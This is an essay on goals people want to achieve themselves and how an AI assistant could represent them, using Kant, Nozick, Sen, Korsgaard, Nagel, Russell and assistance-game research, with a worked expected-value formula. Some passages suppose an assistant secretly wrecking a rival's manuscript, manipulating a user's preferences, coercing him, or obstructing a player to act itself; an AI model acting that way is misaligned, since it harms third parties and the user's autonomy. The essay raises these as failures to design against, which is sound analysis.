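# Goals people want to achieve themselves, and how an AI that serves them should treat those goals

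## Goals that are met only if the person does the thing

People want many things that someone else could get for them, such as a dry roof or a parcel that arrives on time, and they rarely mind who does the work. But they want to do some things themselves, and in those cases another person can produce the result they wanted without meeting the goal. This is a problem for anyone who tries to help, and a particular kind of problem for an AI system whose whole purpose is to give people what they want.

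A student wants to earn 5,000 euros over the summer. In June her grandmother transfers 5,000 euros to her account. She now has the money she hoped to have by September and can spend it on everything she had planned, but she has not earned it. If she still wants to earn that much, she has to work.

A man has wanted for years to write a novel about his home town, and a ghostwriter who knows him well writes it for him. Even if, improbably, the manuscript matches word for word what he would have produced after four years of work, he still has not written a novel about the town. He is also worse off than the student in one respect, because she can earn another 5,000 euros, while he can hardly write a book that is already finished.

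The same is true of decisions. A young woman wants to choose her own career. Her parents choose medicine for her, arrange her place at medical school and pay the fees. She would have chosen medicine too, but her goal is not met, because her parents made the choice.

An *assistant* is an AI whose job is to serve the goals of a person, the *principal*. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. An assistant that maximizes the principal's utility function picks the actions it expects to lead to the courses of events with the highest numbers. An *authorship goal* is a goal that a person meets only by bringing about the result personally.

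An authorship goal requires the result as well as the person's own work, so a man who abandons his novel after four years has not met his goal either. The same bank balance or manuscript can meet the goal in one case and not in another, so whether the student succeeded depends on how the money got there. One can check whether a goal is of this kind by asking whether the person would lose anything they cared about if someone else produced the same result.

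### Where the idea comes from

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a person has a duty to pursue two ends, his own perfection and the happiness of other people. By perfection he meant cultivating one's abilities and one's will to do what duty requires. Kant held that nobody can have a duty to pursue his own happiness, because he wants it anyway, and a duty constrains people to do what they are reluctant to do. He also held that nobody can have a duty to perfect someone else. A person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own notions of duty, and to require a helper to bring that about is to require "something which no other but himself can do". This argument rests on Kant's view that others can force a person into actions that serve their purposes, but cannot force him to make those purposes his own.

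Taken strictly, the argument seems to rule out contributing to another person's moral growth, which teachers and friends plainly do. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, give a milder reading. They suggest that "self-perfection" is a better name for what Kant meant, because the person has to start and take charge of the process, and friends can help only by helping her reach her own ends. On this reading, the contradiction lies in doing the perfecting for her. This also fits the rest of Kant's text better, because he did recognize a duty towards other people's moral well-being, though only a negative duty not to lead them into things that their conscience would later hold against them.

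Kant was writing about moral character. By his own classification, humbler goals such as a summer job or a novel would fall under happiness, which other people can promote and which each person defines for himself. Baron and Fahmy argue that the Kantian duty to help covers personal projects as well as urgent need. But the same difficulty arises with these projects. If a friend adopts a would-be novelist's end as the novelist understands it, the friend's end is that the novelist write the book. The friend can write a book, but he cannot do the novelist's writing of it, just as he cannot set the novelist's ends.

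In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives a person floating in a tank any experiences she likes, including that of writing a great novel. He expected readers to refuse to spend their lives in it, and he took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He then imagined further machines to supply what the tank lacks. A transformation machine turns her into the sort of person she would like to be, in case someone objects that a body in a tank is no particular sort of person, neither brave nor kind nor witty. Another objection is that she makes no difference to the world while in the tank, so Nozick added the *result machine*, which "produces in the world any result you would produce". When several people produce a result together, the machine adds exactly what she would have contributed.

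The result machine removes nearly every other ground for complaint. The novel exists, it is the one she would have written, and real people read it. If she still has a reason to refuse the machine, it must concern who did the writing. Nozick thought that such a reason remained. He was most disturbed by all these machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggested that perhaps people want to live, as an active verb, which no machine can do for them. In a later book, *The Examined Life* (1989), he made the same point about decisions, saying that people want their own free choosing, among other things, to be real and not merely seem real.

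Nozick only suggested this, and he deliberately left out the details of the result machine, so the passage's force depends mostly on the reader's own reaction. A convinced hedonist, who holds that only experiences matter, will regard that reaction as a mistake. Nozick asked readers who said they would plug in to the experience machine whether their first impulse had been to stay out, and whether they had then overruled it because of their theory. An assistant can leave this dispute open because it has to serve what the principal wants. If he wants to write the book, he has that want whether or not a philosopher could talk him out of it. Nozick also thought that contact with reality, including changing it and creating new things in it, is important whether or not anybody desires it, but authorship goals don't depend on that stronger claim.

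The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished getting a result from having a part in it. Sen helped found the capability approach, which judges how people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Within it, he separately assessed how well people succeed in pursuing the goals they have considered and adopted, whether or not those goals are good for them. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains Sen's two measures of this success. A person has *realized agency success* when what she values happens, whether or not she had anything to do with it, and *instrumental agency success* when she played some part in making it happen. Suppose a woman wants two unrelated conflicts, in countries A and B, to end. She works in the peace process for A but has no involvement in B. If peace comes to both, she has realized agency success in both countries and instrumental agency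 success only in A.

Keleher has no quarrel with instrumental agency success. Her objection is that the mere realization of a goal is no success of agency at all, and she makes it with a cake. Alex wants chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one. Bailey may have done so by coincidence, or to please a third person, or after picking up the wrong cake mix. Bailey may even believe that Alex is on a diet and hope to wreck it. Alex gets the cake in every version, so every version is a realized agency success for Alex by Sen's definition. Yet the goal was Alex's and the agency was Bailey's, Keleher argues, and the event reflects no power that Alex has. She is willing to say that it realizes one of Alex's objectives, and perhaps that it adds to Alex's well-being. (Sen has a further notion, effective freedom, for cases in which others act precisely because the person would have chosen it.)

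This disagreement is partly about a word. Sen's label does little harm as long as everyone remembers that it covers only whether the objective came true. The objection is stronger when someone uses the measure as a target. An assistant that tried to maximize realized agency success could keep raising Alex's agency score indefinitely by supplying cakes, even if Alex did nothing.

In Sen's terms, an authorship goal is one that cannot have realized success without instrumental success. If strangers negotiate a peace in country B, the woman's objective is realized if she wants the violence there to stop, but not if she wants to help stop it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has made a similar observation about ambition.

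The reverse does not hold, because instrumental success requires only that the person have some part in the result. A man who gave his ghostwriter the novel's title had some part in it, but hardly anyone would say that he wrote it. How much of the work a person must do, and which part, is a hard question that the definition leaves open.

Carrying out the act herself does not meet a person's goal if other people force her to do it. Keleher describes a voter who intends to vote for Candidate X, runs into armed supporters of X on election day, and votes for X because they force her to. She cast the vote she had intended to cast, but Keleher follows Sen in holding that she did not act as an agent, since other people imposed the action on her. A daughter who signs a medical school's enrolment form because her parents leave her no alternative is in much the same position, since she did not choose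 to enrol.

People don't want to achieve every goal themselves. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose and work for what they have. Philip Pettit (2001), who reports the charge, thought it would be damaging if accurate. It would certainly damage a theory that treated every goal as an authorship goal. Most people who hope for peace in country B simply want peace, and someone who felt cheated because others achieved it first would seem rather vain. Alex, as far as anyone can tell, just wants cake. The wording of a wish often doesn't show which kind of goal it is. Someone who says "I want to fix the roof" may want a dry house, or may be looking forward to doing the repair.

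### Experience, skill and admiration

People who want to do something themselves usually have other goals too. An assistant could easily mistake one of these for the goal of doing it themselves, and pursue it efficiently without helping them do the thing themselves.

Wanting to do something is different from wanting the experience of having done it. Nozick pointed out that in some cases people want the experience, or the belief that they have done the thing, only because they first want to do it. Suppose a novelist woke up tomorrow with vivid false memories of four years' writing and somebody else's manuscript on his desk. His goal would be fully met if he wanted only the experience, but if he wanted to write the book, somebody would have deceived him about the thing he cared about.

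Wanting to build skill is a different motive, because the skill is for later use. Kant urged people to cultivate their faculties of mind and body so that they would be ready for whatever ends they might later adopt, and a person can write a first novel in that spirit, as training for other work. We can test for this motive by imagining that the writer learns he will never write again after this book. He would no longer have a reason to finish if he were only practising, but if he wanted to have written this particular book, he would have as much reason as before and might feel it more strongly.

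Nozick describes a person who takes pride in artistic accomplishments while critics and friends only pretend to admire the work and snicker in private. Few parents would want that life for a child, which shows that people want admiration to be sincere. The example does not isolate authorship, though, since nothing in it suggests that someone else made the work. A better test of authorship is a man who publishes a ghostwritten book under his own name and is never found out. His readers' admiration is sincere, but he did not write the book. He has lost nothing if he only wanted to be admired. If he wanted to *deserve* the admiration, he may care about authorship only as a condition of deserving praise, but he still needs to have written the book.

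People usually have several of these wants at once. The student may want the money, a first experience of work, her family's respect and the fact of having earned the money herself, without ever having distinguished between them. Her grandmother's transfer completely satisfies the first, which is one reason such a gift can be both welcome and slightly deflating.

### The problem for an assistant

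Suppose a principal has an authorship goal, and the assistant's instruction is to bring about what the principal wants. For most wants this instruction is clear enough, and a more capable assistant can satisfy more of them. For the novel, the assistant's ability to write novels is of no direct use. Even a manuscript much better than the principal would ever have managed would not give him what he wants, because he wants to write it himself. By finishing the book, the assistant may also use up his chance to write it, as the ghostwriter did.

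An assistant may still be able to do a good deal. Baron and Fahmy describe friends who can help a person towards her ends as long as she stays in charge, and an assistant might do the same. But the principal has to perform the act that meets the goal. An assistant that ranks its options by their results will tend to favour doing the task itself, quickly and well, and that option is certain to fail for this kind of goal. Whether the assistant's calculations reflect the failure depends on how someone has written the goal down. A ghostwritten novel meets the goal "the novel exists" but not "the principal writes the novel."

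## Putting such a goal into an AI's utility function

A designer who wants an assistant to respect the novelist's goal has to specify both that the book exists and that he wrote it. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains how two such parts fit together in an ordinary ambition, using the example of a philosopher who wants to write a book about Kant's ethics so good that every ethics class will require it. On Korsgaard's account, the philosopher thinks someone should write a good book on Kant, and she wants to be that someone. If she instead wanted classes to require her book, and planned to write a good one as a means to that, Korsgaard thinks her ambition would be plain vanity, because the philosopher would then be content if every class required a bad book, provided it was hers.

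The thought that someone should write the book gives everyone who accepts it the same aim, and philosophers call such reasons *agent-neutral*. The wish to be the author is *agent-relative*, because nobody can state it fully without mentioning the person who has it. Korsgaard admits that the wish isn't always noble, since the philosopher may enjoy adulation and feel competitive towards others in her field. But her wish gives her no reason to stop another Kant scholar from finishing a book. Korsgaard calls such interference a familiar perversion of ambition, and she finds the same perversion in love, when someone who wants to make his darling happy tries to prevent anyone else from doing so.

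Some ambitions fit this pattern badly. A climber need not believe that the mountain needed climbing, or that the world is better off each time somebody gets to the top. Korsgaard replies that the climber can still explain what is good about climbing it, such as the wider views or overcoming fear, and that other people can understand this and might come to share the interest. That seems right, but another person's climb would still achieve little or none of the climber's own goal.

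### Whether anyone else has a reason to help

Thomas Nagel held that ambitions of this sort give other people hardly any reason to act. In his 1979 contribution to *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, he compared having a bad headache with badly wanting to become a first-rate pianist. Anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop. His reason to practise the piano may be just as strong as his reason to want the headache gone, but other people have very little reason to care whether he practises. In a later book, *The View from Nowhere*, he used the example of wanting to climb Kilimanjaro. As Korsgaard reports it, this wish can justify the climb for the person who has it, but it does not give anyone else a reason to help.

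Nagel called these *reasons of autonomy*. In a handout on the later book, MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes them as reasons that come from things a person values by choice, that other people generally don't share, and that don't concern how life feels from the inside. Nagel explained why other people generally don't share them by distinguishing between recognizing a perspective and adopting it. An outsider can see that the pianist has a reason to practise, but he would have that reason himself only if he adopted the pianist's ambition, which nothing obliges him to do.

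Nagel accepted that outsiders have some reasons to care whether a person achieves a goal. Success is pleasant and failure painful, and everyone has reason to care about other people's pleasure and pain. He also thought everyone has reason to care that people have the liberty and the means to lead their own lives. But he denied that satisfying a preference has value in itself, from no particular point of view. The MIT handout objects that he may never have argued for this. Everyone seems to value getting to do what they want, and not exactly by choice.

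Korsgaard rejects Nagel's conclusion for a different reason. In her view, people should help with one another's ambitions out of respect for those who have them, whether or not they see much value in the ambitions. Nobody has to promote everyone's projects, which would be impossible, but when someone nearby needs help right now to carry out an ambition, others have a reason to help.

An assistant doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, which is about what a person's ambition requires of strangers. Its designers built it to serve its principal, so its position is closer to a friend's than a stranger's. Friends are an exception in both Korsgaard's account and Nagel's. Korsgaard says nobody "except possibly my friends" has a reason to care whether she or someone else writes the book. As she reports Nagel's view, a friend should care whether you achieve your ambitions even if they serve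 no wider good.

The comparison with a friend has limits. A friend has ambitions of his own that compete for his time, and he can expect something in return for his help. He also has only a few friends, whereas a single AI model may be working for two scholars who each hope to write the standard book on Kant. The AI cannot consistently have the goal that each of them beats the other. It can help each with her own book without trying to influence which becomes the standard one, as Korsgaard's remark about rival authors already suggests.

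### When the assistant should stand back

Korsgaard's two parts can be written as two numbers. The *result value*, v, is what the finished result is worth to the principal, whoever produced it. The *authorship value*, a, is how much more it is worth to him if he produced it himself. Doing the task takes effort, c, and he succeeds with probability p.

Suppose the assistant can do the task without fail and at no cost to the principal. If it does, he gets v. If it stands back, he pays c whatever happens, and with probability p he ends up with v + a. If he fails, he has no result at all. On average, then, standing back gives him p(v + a) − c. The assistant should stand back when

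p(v + a) − c > v.

Adding c to both sides, dividing by p and subtracting v gives the authorship value that this requires:

a > (v + c)/p − v.

The same condition is easier to interpret as pa − c > (1 − p)v. The left side is the principal's expected gain from authorship, minus the effort. The right side is his expected loss from the chance that he fails where the assistant would succeed.

For the novelist, let v = 10, a = 20, c = 5 and p = 0.6. If the assistant writes the novel, he gets 10. If it stands back, he gets an expected 0.6 × 30 − 5 = 13, so it should stand back. Standing back lowers the expected value he gets from the novel existing by 4, but adds 7 in expected authorship value after subtracting c. With these values of v, c and p, standing back is better if a is above 15/0.6 − 10 = 15, and here it is 20.

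The assistant can do better than keep out of the way. Suppose its coaching raises his chance of finishing to 0.9 while leaving the book entirely his. The expected value to him is then 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22, more than twice what the ghostwritten novel would be worth to him. Coaching is *enabling* help, which makes a person better able to do a task himself, as opposed to *substitution*, in which the assistant does the task for him.

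An assistant that counts only results leaves out a, the value the principal places on achieving the goal personally. It values the novelist's own attempt at 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 and a book it writes itself at 10, so it writes the book. Since the probability of success p is at most 1 and the effort c is greater than 0, pv − c is always less than v, the value of the result. An assistant of this kind therefore never leaves the job to the principal when it can do it reliably itself, however much the principal cares about being the author.

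If the result value rises to 100 and everything else stays the same, the principal might be a medical researcher who wants to find a cure herself. Standing back gives 0.6 × 120 − 5 = 67, while producing the cure gives 100, so the assistant should produce it. She loses the authorship she wanted, but she values the cure far more. Standing back would be right only if she valued authorship at more than 75.

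| Case | Assistant does the task | Principal does it | Principal does it, counting results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, unaided (p = 0.6) | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Novel, coached (p = 0.9) | 10 | 22 | 4 |
| Cure, unaided (p = 0.6) | 100 | 67 | 55 |
| Cure, coached (p = 0.9) | 100 | 103 | 85 |

The last row shows that if coaching could raise the researcher's chance of success to 0.9, she would do slightly better by trying to find the cure herself. Solving the condition for p shows that standing back is better for the person when the chance of success exceeds (v + c)/(v + a), which is 0.5 for the novel and 0.875 for the cure. But these figures count only what the cure is worth to her, and the patients would bear most of the one-in-ten risk of having no cure. If she cares enough about them to put v at 200, the coached attempt is worth 193 to her and a cure found by the assistant is worth 200, so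 the assistant should find it. If she doesn't, the patients' interests are still a reason for the assistant to find the cure, but her utility function leaves them out.

The climber is at the other extreme. If nobody gains anything from a robot's reaching the summit, v is zero and substitution has no value. The only question is then whether the climb is worth the climber's effort, which it is if a exceeds c/p.

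In the formula, the principal gets a only if he succeeds, but people often enjoy the work itself, even when they fail. That enjoyment belongs in c, which it lowers and can even make negative. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand to AI agents, found that their choices reflected the experience of taking part as well as trust and financial benefit. This is evidence that v alone leaves out something people care about, though it doesn't separate the pleasure of doing a thing from the worth of having done it.

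The formula also assumes that the assistant's novel would be worth as much as the principal's, but a very capable assistant might write a better one. With the numbers above, its version would have to be worth more than 13 to the principal to be a better option than his working alone, and more than 22 to be better than his working with a coach. Authorship value therefore protects him against a more skilful assistant only up to a point. The formula also assumes that nobody finishes the book if he gives up. A guaranteed rescue would change the payoff of failing and perhaps the value of success.

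Korsgaard's remark about rival authors points to a more serious problem. Suppose there is room for only one novel about the town, and a neighbour is about to finish hers. If the assistant lets her, the principal gets v, or 10. If it quietly wrecks her manuscript, he keeps his chance at 13. An assistant that simply maximized his total would wreck it. The designer can prevent this by having the assistant count the term a only when deciding whether to take over the principal's task itself, and never when deciding what to do to other people.

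### Copying the goal or caring about the person

This all assumes that the assistant is working for the principal's total. A designer could try to arrange that in several ways, and the assistant would treat the novelist quite differently under each.

The crudest way is to have the assistant copy whatever goals it detects. If it infers that a man's goal is "I write a good novel about my home town" and copies that goal, "I" now refers to the assistant, so it writes the novel itself instead of helping the man write it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the mistake with a robot that watches people in the morning. The robot can learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. The paper's remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing reward for the human and let it learn what the human finds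 rewarding.

The mistake is obvious with coffee, because the human doesn't get any, but it is easy to miss with the novel. The man has a finished manuscript, and anyone who saw only that would think the assistant had helped.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes how Nagel first defined agent-relative reasons. Their general form contains a *free-agent variable*, which refers back to whoever has the reason. For an authorship goal, the form is roughly "x has reason to bring it about that x writes the book". If the assistant puts itself in both places, it has reason to write the book itself. To help, it has to put itself in the first place and the principal in the second, so that it has reason to bring it about that the principal writes the book. The assistant then wants this for the principal, as a friend would. This is neither of Nagel's two options, because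 the assistant does more than recognize the principal's ambition but doesn't adopt it in the way he has it.

An assistant with the goal "the principal writes a good novel" will coach him and find him a quiet room rather than write the novel itself. But if it has no other goal, it would trade his marriage for a slightly better chance of a finished manuscript, because the goal doesn't account for his effort or his other wants. It would keep pushing him after he had lost interest, and might even lock him in his study. In Keleher's example, armed men force a voter to vote as she had intended. This suggests that a book written under compulsion would not be the achievement the principal wanted, but the wording of the goal doesn't exclude compulsion.

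The obvious fix is to have the assistant pursue the principal's welfare as a whole. How it then treats the novel depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

*Hedonism* counts only pleasure and pain, so a hedonist assistant will let the man write if the work and the pride of finishing will make him happier than the alternatives. But by that measure, false memories of having written the book would be just as good. The assistant might also try to rid him of the wish to write it. Nagel remarked that if someone is incapable of learning all the Beethoven sonatas, it would be better if he didn't want to, because frustration hurts. Nagel considered this reason only a faint echo of the ambition itself, which is to learn the sonatas, not to have the pleasure of having learned them. A hedonist assistant would take only the pleasure and frustration into account.

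*Desire-based* theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. An assistant built on such a theory counts writing the novel as good for the man because he wants to write it, weighs this against his other wants, and stops counting it when he no longer wants to write it. Of the three theories, this one best matches the formula, where v, a and c all measure how much things matter to the principal. Nagel's doubts about the value of satisfying preferences do little to weaken this approach, because he denied that strangers have a general reason to satisfy them, whereas the assistant's job gives it a reason.

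However, an assistant can change a person's desires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, warns in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings to gradually make his preferences easier to satisfy. An assistant that persuaded the novelist that only snobs care who wrote a book would reduce *a* to zero. It could then write the book for him, and this would score well under the formula. Counting only the desires he had at the start would prevent this, but it would also tie him to ambitions he had outgrown for good reasons. Russell raises the same difficulty when he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035.

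*Objective-list* theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. If the list includes achievement, the assistant has a reason to leave the novel to the novelist. It also has a reason to leave a leaking roof to a man who just wants a dry house, since mending a roof is an achievement too. If the list includes health, knowledge and friendship but not achievement, the assistant has no direct reason to leave the work to either of them. In both cases, the value of authorship depends on the list rather than on what the person wants. An assistant that refuses to mend the roof so that the man can achieve something is being paternalistic, meaning it overrides his choice for his own good.

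An authorship goal is something a particular person wants, so an assistant meant to respect it should start from that person's desires. Those desires should name the person and have some protection against tampering.

### A game in which it can matter who acts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned their remedy for the coffee mistake into a formal model, now called the *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Researchers still use it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, studies a version in which the two take turns.

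The game starts in some state of the world, and a parameter θ encodes what the human wants. The human can see θ, but the machine has only a probability for each value θ might have. At every step, both players observe the state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. The machine revises its probabilities as it watches what the human does. Each player follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

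Because the machine gains only when the human gains, the human has reason to teach and the machine has reason to learn, so nobody has to program in teaching or learning as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a human who does the task as if the machine weren't there is not always playing the game well. She may do better to accept a smaller reward now and show the machine more clearly what she wants. A person with an authorship goal could show the machine this goal by making a point of doing a task herself, or by telling the machine to leave it alone.

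The reward in this model has the form R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state, h the human's action and m the machine's. Separating h from m matters for authorship because if the reward depended on the state alone, it would be the same for a finished manuscript whoever had typed it. With the actions included, θ can encode both the human's wish for a page to exist and their wish to have written it. The players then receive one amount for any good page and an additional amount if the human wrote it.

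The reward at each step of an assistance game depends on the current state and actions. When the novel is finished, these may not show who wrote chapter three. The designer can solve this by including in the state a record of who did what. The two values in the formula then fit into the game without any change to its rules.

People who build assistance games don't always use this freedom. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example where a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items in all, while the robot can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind, and θ is how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. The reward is the number of items weighted by that preference, so a paperclip counts the same whoever made it. This is a sensible way to model an office's supplies, but no value of θ can express that a person likes making her own two paperclips.

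The reward in a much larger game also doesn't depend on who does the work. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house, so the assistant has to guess it from what the human builds. Both players receive +1 whenever either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and −1 whenever either does so incorrectly. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house. The share of the plan completed rose from about 71 to 80 per cent, and the simulated human's building actions fell from 200 to 158. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

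Laidlaw and colleagues counted the drop in human actions as a success. It probably was one for their participants, who were copying a house design the researchers had given them, which few people care about doing themselves. But many people play Minecraft because they like building. For a player who wanted to build the house herself, the same drop would mean the assistant had taken over part of what she came to do.

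One of their experiments came close to the coffee mistake. An earlier version of the assistant had learned to build almost nothing, since most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. To get it to build more, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own actions. They noted that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the player from acting so that it could take the actions itself. A reward that counts blocks regardless of who places them gives the assistant no reason to obstruct the player, but also no reason to leave her any blocks to place.

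### Russell's shoelaces

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the book, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said people ask him whether this would eliminate human autonomy. He answered that it would not, because people don't want to become feeble and dependent in the long run, and a machine that served their preferences would take that into account. Sometimes it would refuse to help and say, "You have to tie your shoelaces yourself", as parents do at some point with a child.

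The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, found this picture somewhat patronizing, and Russell largely agreed. Russell said that people are not the machines' children and don't want to be, and that no relationship in nature or human society offers a good model. The shoelace example also differs from the novelist's case, because a parent stops tying a child's laces so that the child will learn, even if the child only wants them tied, while an assistant that leaves the novel to the novelist is doing what he wants.

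Still, the reply does answer the objection that an AI devoted to satisfying preferences must hand people finished results because preferences can only be about results. Russell describes preferences as ranking complete futures, and a complete future includes who did what. A novelist can therefore rank a future in which he writes his book differently from one in which he finds it on his desk. The formula and the assistance game both represent such a ranking. In principle, a machine that maximizes a person's preferences can therefore have a reason to stand back that comes from those preferences, without a separate rule about autonomy.

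The reply assumes that the machine has learned the preference, but a machine can learn only what its designers have made it able to represent. In the Minecraft game, θ is only a plan of the finished house. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, and none of them includes the player's wish to lay the roof herself. She could build for years, or undo every block the assistant placed, and the assistant would only revise its estimate of what the house should look like. Any machine that starts by giving a possibility zero probability has the same problem, since no evidence can then raise it.

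Even an AI that accounts for authorship can misjudge how much it matters. Suppose the novelist's assistant assigns equal probability to a being 20 and a being 0. The average is 10, below the required 15. Standing back then seems to be worth 7 and writing the book 10, so the assistant writes the book if it must choose without asking him. It has represented his goal correctly and maximized his expected utility, but he has lost the chance to write the book himself, which is what he wanted.

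Russell worries that people may not build machines that stand back. In his 2022 essay, he imagines a future in which people grow steadily weaker as machines take over running civilization. The machines might agree that this is undesirable and volunteer to hold back. But exertion is tiring, he writes, and people may shortsightedly design AI systems to be "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". In the formula, these designers would be setting *a* lower than their users would on reflection, though most users might welcome the extra help when they are tired.

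## What makes an achievement a person's own when an AI can do the task

In the formula, a principal gets the authorship value when he produced the result himself. This is easy to apply when he works alone or when someone hands him a finished manuscript. But most help falls between these cases, and an assistant needs to know how much help a person can accept before the result stops being his.

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory in her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in a product. Without the conditions of difficulty and competence, an acorn's growth into an oak would also count. The product need not be worth anything. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet climbing it is a great achievement, while getting there by helicopter is hardly one at all.

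What counts as difficult depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for Bradford. Requiring competence rules out flukes such as a lottery win but still allows for luck, which played a large part in the development of penicillin. Bradford explains competence roughly as knowledge. According to *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016), she holds that a person competently causes a product if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot requires more such beliefs than tying a shoe.

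The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm adapted this account to ask how automation affects work. According to Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), they judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the output is, what the person contributed to causing it, how much effort, time or stress it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. The contribution has to be substantial and more than luck. They weigh the four together, so a person can do badly on one and still have achieved something.

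### One song, four kinds of help

Suppose a woman who plays the guitar a little wants to write a song for her sister's wedding. She types two sentences about her sister into an AI system, and it returns a complete song. She asked for it freely, and it may be better than anything she could have written. But it took her almost no effort, and her causal contribution was too small for the song to be her own achievement. Her request explains why the song exists, but very little about how it goes. She also fails Bradford's tests, because asking was easy and she doesn't know how her two sentences led to that melody.

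If the AI drafts the song and she edits it, the causal condition fails for every part she leaves alone. If she changes two words, she has only corrected the AI's song. If she replaces the chorus with one she wrote, only the chorus is hers. Hard work doesn't make up for this. Even if she spent three weeks polishing the draft, longer than she would have taken to write her own song, she would still be its editor.

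A draft can also limit what the editor thinks of. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, quote a young mathematician who gets stuck less often thanks to AI's suggestions but has missed a few obvious observations because the AI didn't suggest them. Given five ideas, the mathematician finds it hard to look for a sixth. The songwriter may likewise base her new chorus on the old one more than she notices.

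All the conditions can still be met if the AI only criticizes her drafts. It tells her that the second verse drags, and she decides whether that is true and what to do about it. But criticism turns into drafting if the AI writes a better line for her instead of telling her that a line is flat and letting her fix it. And if she accepts many corrections without seeing why any of them helps, she lacks the understanding that Bradford's competence requires, even though she typed every word.

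The AI might instead teach her harmony and leave her to write the song. That would meet all the conditions about her own part in it, although the song may be clumsy. But Bradford measures difficulty by effort, so if the lessons make songwriting easier, they seem to make the song less of an achievement. Von Kriegstein raises a similar problem about the swimmer Michael Phelps. On Bradford's account, winning Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for Phelps than swimming a mile in an hour is for a third-grader. Danaher and Nyholm count time spent in training as part of what goes into an achievement. That seems right, and it means months of harmony lessons add to her achievement.

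| Help from the AI | Value of the song | Her causal contribution | Cost to her | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the song | Probably high | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Drafts it for her to edit | Probably high | Fails for whatever she keeps | Depends on the editing | Yes |
| Criticizes her drafts | Depends on her | Met | Met | Yes |
| Teaches her harmony | Depends on her | Met | Met | Yes |

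An authorship goal depends mainly on the causal condition. If a tune comes to the woman in the bath and she finishes the song ten minutes later, Bradford would not call it much of an achievement, but she has written her sister a song, which is what she wanted. *Not Always Worth the Effort*, by Sukaina Hirji, criticizes Bradford's theory for concentrating on the will and argues that an achievement can express other human capacities. Creativity is one of these, so the song would count as more of an achievement on Hirji's view than on Bradford's.

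Some people want the difficulty, and an assistant should find out whether the person it serves is one of them. A woman who uses software to turn her humming into sheet music has still written the song, but the software might keep her from achieving her goal if she wanted to prove that she could do the whole job, including the notation.

### Sharing the credit

People achieve many things together. The members of a band can truthfully say "we wrote this song" even if none of them can say "I wrote it". Danaher and Nyholm suggest that workers who lose tasks to machines might take pride in what the whole team produces, but they admit that this pride could feel empty to someone whose part has become marginal. Pride in the band's songs would help a bassist who still writes the bass line more than one who now only checks the cables.

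Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can have achievements of its own. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, met Bradford's conditions, so the victory was the program's own achievement. Karlan doubts this in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, because learning Go was not difficult for the program in any obvious sense and it probably had no beliefs or desires to act on. On either view, the verses the AI wrote are not the songwriter's achievement. They are the AI's if it can achieve things, and otherwise they may be nobody's or may belong partly to the people whose songs it learned from.

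A goal can also require more than one person to do the work. If the woman and her brother want to write the song together, an AI that supplies his verses defeats the goal even if she writes all of her own. An assistant that served only her might not detect this, because she would finish sooner and spend less time waiting for her brother.

It can be hard to tell who contributed what in a conversation. One mathematician in the survey found AI at least as helpful as an academic adviser, but sometimes couldn't tell whether an idea came from the AI or from their own thinking during the discussion. Human co-authors often can't tell either. They usually share the credit, but sharing it with a program is less satisfying for someone who wanted the idea to be their own.

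Experiments suggest that people's feelings of ownership partly follow their causal contribution. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced texts with a language model. Participants generally didn't feel that the AI-generated texts were theirs, yet they didn't publicly declare the AI as an author. Personalizing the texts didn't change this effect, but participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over a text. This fits the causal condition, because matching a text to a person's style doesn't increase her contribution to it.

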